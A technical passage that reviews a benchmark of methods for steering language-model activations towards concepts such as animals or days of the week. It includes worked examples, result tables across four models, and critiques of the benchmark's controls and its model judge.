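### Finding a basis and an offset

Five of the ten methods produce an affine subspace, which consists of the points Lz + b. All five use the mean activation over the concept's examples as the offset b. They differ in how they choose the basis L, a matrix whose k columns are the directions in which points can move away from b:

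- **PCA** keeps the k main directions of variation in the activations.
- **Factor analysis** uses the loadings of a mixture of factor analyzers with a single region.
- **Pairwise difference in means** subtracts every instance's centroid from every other's, stacks the differences in a matrix and keeps its k main directions.
- **The linear probe** trains a classifier to tell the instances apart and keeps the k main directions of its weights.
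- **The Schatten probe** does the same, with a penalty during training that favours weights with few independent directions.

The earlier centroids for mammals (5, 0, 10), birds (−3, 4, 10) and fish (−3, −4, 10) show how the pairwise method works. If each class has the same number of examples, the offset is the average of the centroids, b = (−0.33, 0, 10). The differences between pairs of centroids are (8, −4, 0), (8, 4, 0) and (0, 8, 0). Their squares add up to 128 in the first coordinate, 96 in the second and 0 in the third, and the cross terms cancel. The first basis direction is therefore (1, 0, 0) and the second is (0, 1, 0). All three centroids have the same third coordinate, so it appears only in the offset.

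PCA on the three centroids would give the same two directions. The same equivalence holds for any number of centroids K, because the sum of squared differences over all pairs is K times the sum of squared deviations from the mean. The pairwise method is therefore PCA with each instance's 100 sentences averaged first, which helps explain why the two perform alike.

The remaining methods don't produce an affine subspace centred on the concept's mean. The ordinary difference in means and the trained vector of ReFT-r1 each give a single direction. The autoencoder method uses as its basis up to 16 features that best separate the concept from other text. These three methods have no offset, so their subspaces pass through the origin. The mixture of factor analyzers uses whichever of its 9,000 regions best separates the concept from other text, with that region's centroid as the offset. The tenth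 method is the spline.

### Sampling a point and steering towards it

To sample from an affine subspace, one draws k random coefficients from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and computes

s = Lz + b

The intervention then moves the current activation h part of the way to the sampled point:

h′ = (1 − α)h + αs

The researchers chose α by grid search and decayed it exponentially over the reply, so that the concept appears early and the model can then return to the question.

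Suppose the third coordinate in the animal example represents how much the text is about animals at all. Take an activation h = (1, 1, 2), coefficients z = (−2, 3) and α = 0.8.

| | Sampled point s | Steered activation h′ |
|---|---|---|
| With the offset | (−2.33, 3, 10) | (−1.67, 2.6, 8.4) |
| Without the offset | (−2, 3, 0) | (−1.4, 2.6, 0.4) |

The first two coordinates favour birds over mammals and fish in both rows. With the offset, the third coordinate rises from 2 to 8.4, so the model should write about a bird. Without the offset, it falls to 0.4, so the model is still steered towards birds over other animals, but no longer towards mentioning an animal at all.

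Choosing σ is harder, because a plane extends without limit. Appapogu and colleagues recorded the lengths of the model's activations on 805 ordinary instructions and tried ten values of σ between the shortest and the longest. For each method and rank, they kept the value that put the largest share of sampled points within this range, taking the largest σ if there was a tie. This rule gives the points realistic lengths but doesn't guarantee that they are near any real activation about animals. It also uses the same σ for every direction in the basis, although animals may vary much more along some than others.

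### Measuring coverage with entropy

A good representation should be exclusive, so that its points yield only the concept, and complete, so that they yield all of it. A judge model measures exclusivity by giving each reply a concept score from 0 to 2, as in AxBench. To measure completeness, the researchers added a diversity score based on Shannon entropy, which is high when many outcomes are about equally common.

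The judge extracts every animal named in the 150 replies (30 samples on each of five prompts) and assigns each to a subcategory or to "other". If animal i makes up a share pᵢ of the mentions, the instance diversity is

D = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log Z

For animals, the complete list is unknown, so Z is the number of replies, 150. Category diversity uses the same formula with the shares of the subcategories and Z = 7 (six subcategories plus "other"). The diversity score is the sum of instance diversity and category diversity. For days and years, which have no subcategories, it is twice the instance diversity.

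Suppose the replies mention a lion 50 times, an eagle 25 times and a penguin 25 times. The shares 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 have an entropy of 1.5 bits, and dividing that by log₂ 150 (7.23) gives an instance diversity of 0.21. Mammals and birds each have half of the mentions, so the entropy across categories is 1 bit, and dividing that by log₂ 7 (2.81) gives a category diversity of 0.36. The table compares this example with two other invented outcomes.

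| Animals mentioned in 150 replies | Instance diversity | Category diversity | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 lions, 25 eagles, 25 penguins | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| All 30 listed animals, equally often | 0.68 | 0.92 | 1.60 |
| 12 different animals once each, two per subcategory | 0.50 | 0.92 | 1.42 |

In the last row, at most 12 of the 150 replies mention an animal, but the score is still 1.42 because the shares are calculated over mentions, not replies. A method can therefore score well on diversity while rarely producing the concept.

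The overall score is the harmonic mean of the average scores for concept, fluency, instruction-following and diversity. It is more lenient than the AxBench score, which the researchers also report, because AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each reply's three ratings before averaging across replies. If one reply gets a 2 on all three AxBench ratings and another gets a 0 for the concept and a 2 on the rest, their harmonic means are 2 and 0, which average to 1. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 2 and 2, whose harmonic mean is 1.5.

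*A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) sets a stricter test, called containment. A subspace passes if it represents a concept fully and the space outside it does not represent the concept at all. Sampling cannot establish the second condition, because a subspace could yield every animal while another part of the activation holds the same information.

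### Overall scores

The table gives the overall scores out of 2, with standard deviations.

| Method | Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.98 ± 0.32 | 1.75 ± 0.08 | 1.61 ± 0.10 | 1.71 ± 0.10 |
| Pairwise difference in means | 1.59 ± 0.11 | 1.45 ± 0.24 | 1.26 ± 0.29 | 1.22 ± 0.47 |
| Factor analysis | 1.58 ± 0.11 | 1.45 ± 0.25 | 1.25 ± 0.29 | 1.23 ± 0.45 |
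| PCA | 1.58 ± 0.11 | 1.44 ± 0.28 | 1.24 ± 0.30 | 1.18 ± 0.48 |
| Schatten probe | 1.56 ± 0.12 | 1.38 ± 0.31 | 1.22 ± 0.32 | 1.21 ± 0.45 |
| Linear probe | 1.54 ± 0.13 | 1.35 ± 0.33 | 1.24 ± 0.30 | 1.17 ± 0.50 |
| Mixture region | 1.40 ± 0.17 | 0.92 ± 0.64 | 1.30 ± 0.20 | 0.84 ± 0.44 |
| Autoencoder features | 0.99 ± 0.24 | 1.25 ± 0.19 | 0.89 ± 0.31 | 1.12 ± 0.32 |
| One-direction difference in means | 1.04 ± 0.16 | 1.14 ± 0.22 | 0.74 ± 0.35 | 1.10 ± 0.33 |
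| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 ± 0.33 | 1.02 ± 0.24 | 0.60 ± 0.36 | 0.78 ± 0.42 |
| Random sampling around the centroid | 1.39 ± 0.29 | 0.63 ± 0.51 | 0.31 ± 0.21 | 0.32 ± 0.24 |

The five affine methods beat both one-direction methods in every model, but their scores differ by at most 0.10 within a model, which is too close to rank them. The mixture region's lead on Qwen, 1.30 against 1.26, is also small compared with the spreads, and the method did badly on Gemma-3-27B and Llama.

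The spreads reflect differences between both concepts and versions of the data, but most of the variation seems to come from the concepts. On days of the week, the pairwise method scored 1.81 on Llama with a standard deviation of 0.01. Its average over all six concepts was 1.22, so the other five average about 1.10. A good result on days of the week is therefore weak evidence of how well a method works on animals or plants.

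Prompting was best in the three larger models. Its instructions named the concept and included three worked examples. Gemma-3-1B often failed to follow them and had a concept score of only 0.67 when prompted, so steering did much better on that model. Prompting's lead is larger on the AxBench score, which penalises every reply without the concept. It scored 1.70 on Llama and 1.38 on Qwen, about twice the pairwise method's 0.83 and 0.69.

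### More of the concept, not much more variety

The case for subspaces is that a single direction collapses onto a few instances. The component scores don't show much of this.

| Score | Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept, one direction | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Concept, pairwise | 1.64 | 1.34 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Concept, prompting | 0.67 | 1.99 | 1.95 | 1.98 |
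| Diversity, one direction | 1.42 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 1.39 |
| Diversity, pairwise | 1.53 | 1.41 | 1.52 | 1.46 |
| Diversity, prompting | 0.90 | 1.54 | 1.51 | 1.52 |

The pairwise method scores higher than the one-direction method by 0.07 to 0.16 in diversity and by 0.27 to 1.01 in how clearly the concept appears. On Gemma-3-1B, the harmonic mean of the one-direction method's four average scores is 1.07. Replacing only its diversity score with the pairwise method's would raise the mean to 1.08, while replacing only its concept score would raise it to 1.44. Appapogu and colleagues conclude that affine subspaces steer more reliably and have greater recall, but the evidence is much stronger for reliability than for recall.

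The gap between steering and prompting in the larger models also arises because many steered replies lack the concept, though they are nearly as varied as prompted ones. In all three larger models, prompting produced a wider range of instances than the pairwise method but spread them less evenly over the subcategories, with category diversity of 0.62 to 0.67 against 0.75 to 0.81. However, the prompt contained no instruction to vary the instances, and its examples may have influenced which ones the model produced.

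### Running one-direction methods by interpolation

One-direction methods usually add a positive multiple of the vector to the activation. In the benchmark, Appapogu and colleagues instead interpolated towards randomly sampled points, as they did for the other methods. They say they did this because addition reduced diversity, but they give no scores for it.

For a line through the origin, the sampled point is s = zd, where d is the unit vector along the direction. Interpolation then gives

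(1 − α)h + αzd = (1 − α)[h + (α/(1 − α))zd]

Interpolation is addition at strength αz/(1 − α), followed by shrinking the whole activation. At α = 0.5, for example, it adds zd and halves the result. It therefore pushes in the same direction as addition. If it produces more variety, the reason must be either the shrinking, which gives later layers more influence, or the range of strengths the search tried.

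The sampling matters more. The coefficient z has a mean of 0, so by the stated rule, about half of the sampled points lie on the side of the origin that leads away from the concept. If the replies generated from those points never mention the concept, the average concept score cannot exceed 1. Both one-direction methods scored between 0.30 and 0.75 across all four models, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. The affine methods avoid this problem because all their samples include the push towards b.

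It is also unclear whether addition would score worse overall. On Llama, the one-direction method averaged 0.67 for concept, 1.75 for fluency, 1.67 for instruction-following and 1.39 for diversity, with a harmonic mean of 1.18. If addition doubled the concept score and halved the diversity score, the harmonic mean would be 1.19. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how the affine methods would compare with one-direction steering as people normally use it.

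In an earlier study, Shafran and colleagues found that ReFT-r1 beat their mixture centroids. They applied ReFT-r1 by addition, which previous work had found most effective for directions. In the benchmark, the mixture region beats ReFT-r1 on three of the four models. The way of steering may explain part of this reversal, but the two studies also used different concepts and prompts.

### Offset or basis

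The scores of the affine methods changed little across ranks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, apart from slight gains for some concepts. An affine subspace of rank 1 is a single line through the concept's mean activation, and it did nearly as well as a subspace with 16 directions. The autoencoder method, which had up to 16 directions but no offset, scored only slightly better than the one-direction difference in means on three models and slightly worse on the fourth. In the comparison between directions and subspaces, then, where the samples are centred seems to matter more than how many directions they can take.

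When the researchers removed the offset from the affine methods, the scores fell in all four models. This shows that samples should be near the concept, but not that a linear subspace can't contain it. PCA and the pairwise method subtract the mean when they build the basis, so what remains without the offset describes how animals differ but little of what they have in common. A linear subspace with an added direction along the mean would contain the whole affine subspace, but sampling around the origin would still put half of the points on the wrong side.

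To check whether the basis still matters, Appapogu and colleagues sampled around the centroid in every direction of activation space, without any basis. On Gemma-3-1B, this scored 1.39, better than either one-direction method and not far below the affine methods. On the other three models, it scored between 0.31 and 0.63. The researchers think the Gemma result may support the view that concepts are prototypes, meaning typical points, rather than directions. They take the lower scores on the other models as a sign that the basis matters too.

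Another explanation for the low scores is the size of the random step. A random vector with standard deviation σ in each of k directions has a length of about σ√k, which is 2σ for k = 4 and 64σ in Llama's full space of 4,096 dimensions. If the random sampling used the same candidates for σ as the other methods, even its smallest steps would have been about 64 times as long as the shortest real activation. Fluency fell to 0.64 on Llama and 0.27 on Qwen, which suggests the steering mostly broke the text. But on Gemma-3-27B, fluency was 1.62 while the concept score was only 0.36, so broken text can't explain every failure.

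Two further controls would separate the effect of the offset from that of the basis. One is to steer every reply towards the centroid, with no random step. The other is to sample from a random plane through the centroid, with the same rank and step length as the fitted plane. If the random plane did as well as PCA, the fitted directions would contribute nothing to the score.

Xenos and colleagues did vary the reference point and the subspace separately, although for single vectors on AxBench. Measuring a concept from the mean of all concepts instead of from a neutral set improved the vector, and so did projecting it onto a well-chosen subspace. Each change helped even when the other was already in place. The projection added 0.28 to 0.36 points to the ordinary difference in means and 0.17 to 0.19 points to the version with the better reference point.

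### The spline on days

The spline needs ordered values, so the researchers tested it only on days. They sampled positions uniformly along the closed curve, so each stretch between neighboring days was equally likely to be sampled.

| Method | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.87 | 1.80 | 1.86 |
| Spline, all seven days | 1.93 | 1.73 | 1.71 |
| Spline, some days withheld | 1.84 | 1.64 | 1.69 |
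| Factor analysis | 1.84 | 1.72 | 1.80 |
| Pairwise difference in means | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.81 |
| Mixture region | 1.51 | 1.55 | 0.32 |
| One-direction difference in means | 1.33 | 0.55 | 1.39 |

The 1.93 on Gemma-3-27B is the highest score in the table and beats prompting. The paper makes the broader claim that the spline is the best method for the days-of-the-week concept when it has all seven values, but on Qwen the spline leads factor analysis by only 0.01, and on Llama it trails all five affine methods.

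The affine methods also used incomplete sets of days, so the fairer comparison is with the spline that had some days withheld. That spline ties with factor analysis on Gemma-3-27B and does worse on the other two models.

Even if the spline clearly outperformed the other methods, that wouldn't show that the curve between the days is useful. Gupta and colleagues found that Llama tends to treat points on the ring as one day or another. If so, sampling evenly around the ring amounts to picking one of seven days at random. A list of seven centroids would be enough for that, but the benchmark doesn't include such a baseline.

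### Animals that were not on the list

Leaving a subcategory out of the data is a demanding test of whether a geometry reaches values that a list of vectors would miss.

Without the fish, the pairwise method has only the mammal and bird centroids, so its subspace is the line through (5, 0, 10) and (−3, 4, 10). The readout scores fish above birds only where the second coordinate is negative. On this line, that happens only beyond the mammal centroid, where mammals score far higher than either, so fish never score highest at a sampled point. Steering within a subspace can reach a missing group only if the remaining groups happen to vary in that group's direction.

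The judge counted unseen instances in the replies. The table gives the average counts for animals.

| Method | Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor analysis | 72 | 34 | 32 | 25 |
| Pairwise difference in means | 72 | 35 | 32 | 25 |
| Mixture region | 61 | 19 | 59 | 64 |
| Autoencoder features | 36 | 57 | 28 | 34 |
| One-direction difference in means | 41 | 43 | 21 | 29 |
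| ReFT-r1 | 6 | 2 | 14 | 4 |

All the methods produced some unseen animals, so none of them just reproduces its examples. But the ordinary one-direction method produced more unseen animals than the pairwise method on Gemma-3-27B and Llama, which counts against the idea that generalisation comes from the subspace. The mixture's counts depend heavily on which region it selected. On Llama, it produced 64 unseen animals but only 4 unseen countries and 3 unseen vehicles.

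The counts are hard to interpret for two more reasons. The list of mammals consists of beaver, lion, giraffe, horse and koala, so dogs and cats count as unseen. A model that falls back on the animals it names most often may therefore appear to generalise, especially if the count includes repeated mentions. The paper also defines "unseen" once as absent from the examples used to fit the method and once as absent from the whole dataset. If the birds are withheld from fitting, a penguin is unseen only by the first definition.

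Counting how often the withheld subcategory appears would be more direct. The published scores combine the versions that lack a subcategory with those that lack scattered instances, so they don't show whether any method recovered birds without any examples of them.

### Five prompts, one layer and a model judge

Each combination of method, concept and rank has 1,500 test replies, from 30 samples per prompt in each of ten versions of the data, but all the replies answer the same five AlpacaEval prompts. The results may depend on the choice of prompts, since some questions may make it easier to mention an animal than others. The published spreads leave out this uncertainty because the prompts are the same in every version.

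The researchers also reported each method's results at its best rank for each concept, which gives the methods with adjustable rank several attempts and the one-direction methods only one. This probably matters little for the affine methods, since their scores are stable.

The researchers used one fixed layer in each model, chosen partly because published autoencoders were available for it. The choice of layer evidently matters, since scores fell to between 0.43 and 1.15 when they built the representations from token embeddings, which contain no context. The rankings of the methods or the models might change at another middle layer.

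The judge, Qwen-3.6-27B, used generous definitions of some concepts. The words "international" and "foreign" earn full marks for countries, so a reply about foreign policy can get a 2 without naming one. "Traffic" and "street" likewise earn full marks for vehicles, and "garden" for plants. Under the similarly generous diversity prompt, a Jaguar car counts as a big cat. The definition of animals is stricter, so scores for different concepts aren't fully comparable.

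In a study of a related setting by Xenos and colleagues, human raters ranked the methods in the same order as the model judge, but their scores on individual measures differed systematically from the judge's, with the judge stricter about fluency. The large gap between the affine and one-direction methods would therefore probably remain with a different judge, but the differences of a few hundredths among the affine methods might not.

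One control used unrelated nouns, such as "king", "door" and "bread". These words shouldn't share a low-dimensional structure, so they should score poorly, with some improvement as the rank increases. They did on Gemma-3-1B and Llama, but on Gemma-3-27B, and for some methods on Qwen, certain real concepts scored lower than the unrelated nouns. Appapogu and colleagues suggest that the methods missed the structure of those concepts, or that none of the shapes they tested fits it. Common nouns may also be easier to work into an answer than plants or vehicles. Whatever the reason, a high score isn't sufficient evidence that a method has found a coherent concept.

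### Asking for a penguin

Random sampling measures whether penguins appear in any of 150 replies. Someone who wants a reply about a penguin needs to know which coefficients to use, and the benchmark doesn't test that.

There is an obvious candidate. If μₚ is the centroid of the penguin examples, the nearest point in the subspace has the coefficients

z = Lᵀ(μₚ − b)

provided that the columns of L are at right angles and have length 1. With birds in place of penguins, the three-centroid example gives μₚ − b = (−2.67, 4, 0). At rank 2, the coefficients are (−2.67, 4), and the point Lz + b is exactly the bird centroid. At rank 1, only the first coefficient remains and the point is (−3, 0, 10), where birds and fish both score 9. The model has no reason to prefer one to the other.

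The finding that rank hardly matters may not carry over from coverage to selection. At rank 1, small differences between prompts could make some replies about birds and others about fish. These replies would score well on diversity, but half of them would be wrong for someone who asked for birds. Matching thirty animals in general position exactly takes 29 directions. The benchmark stops at 16, which might be enough to separate a penguin from a salmon but not from a duck.

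The existing data, with 100 sentences for each of the 30 animals, would be enough for such a test. At every rank, one could steer towards each animal's point in turn and count how often the reply names that animal. Steering directly to the 30 centroids would be the baseline, since it needs no basis.
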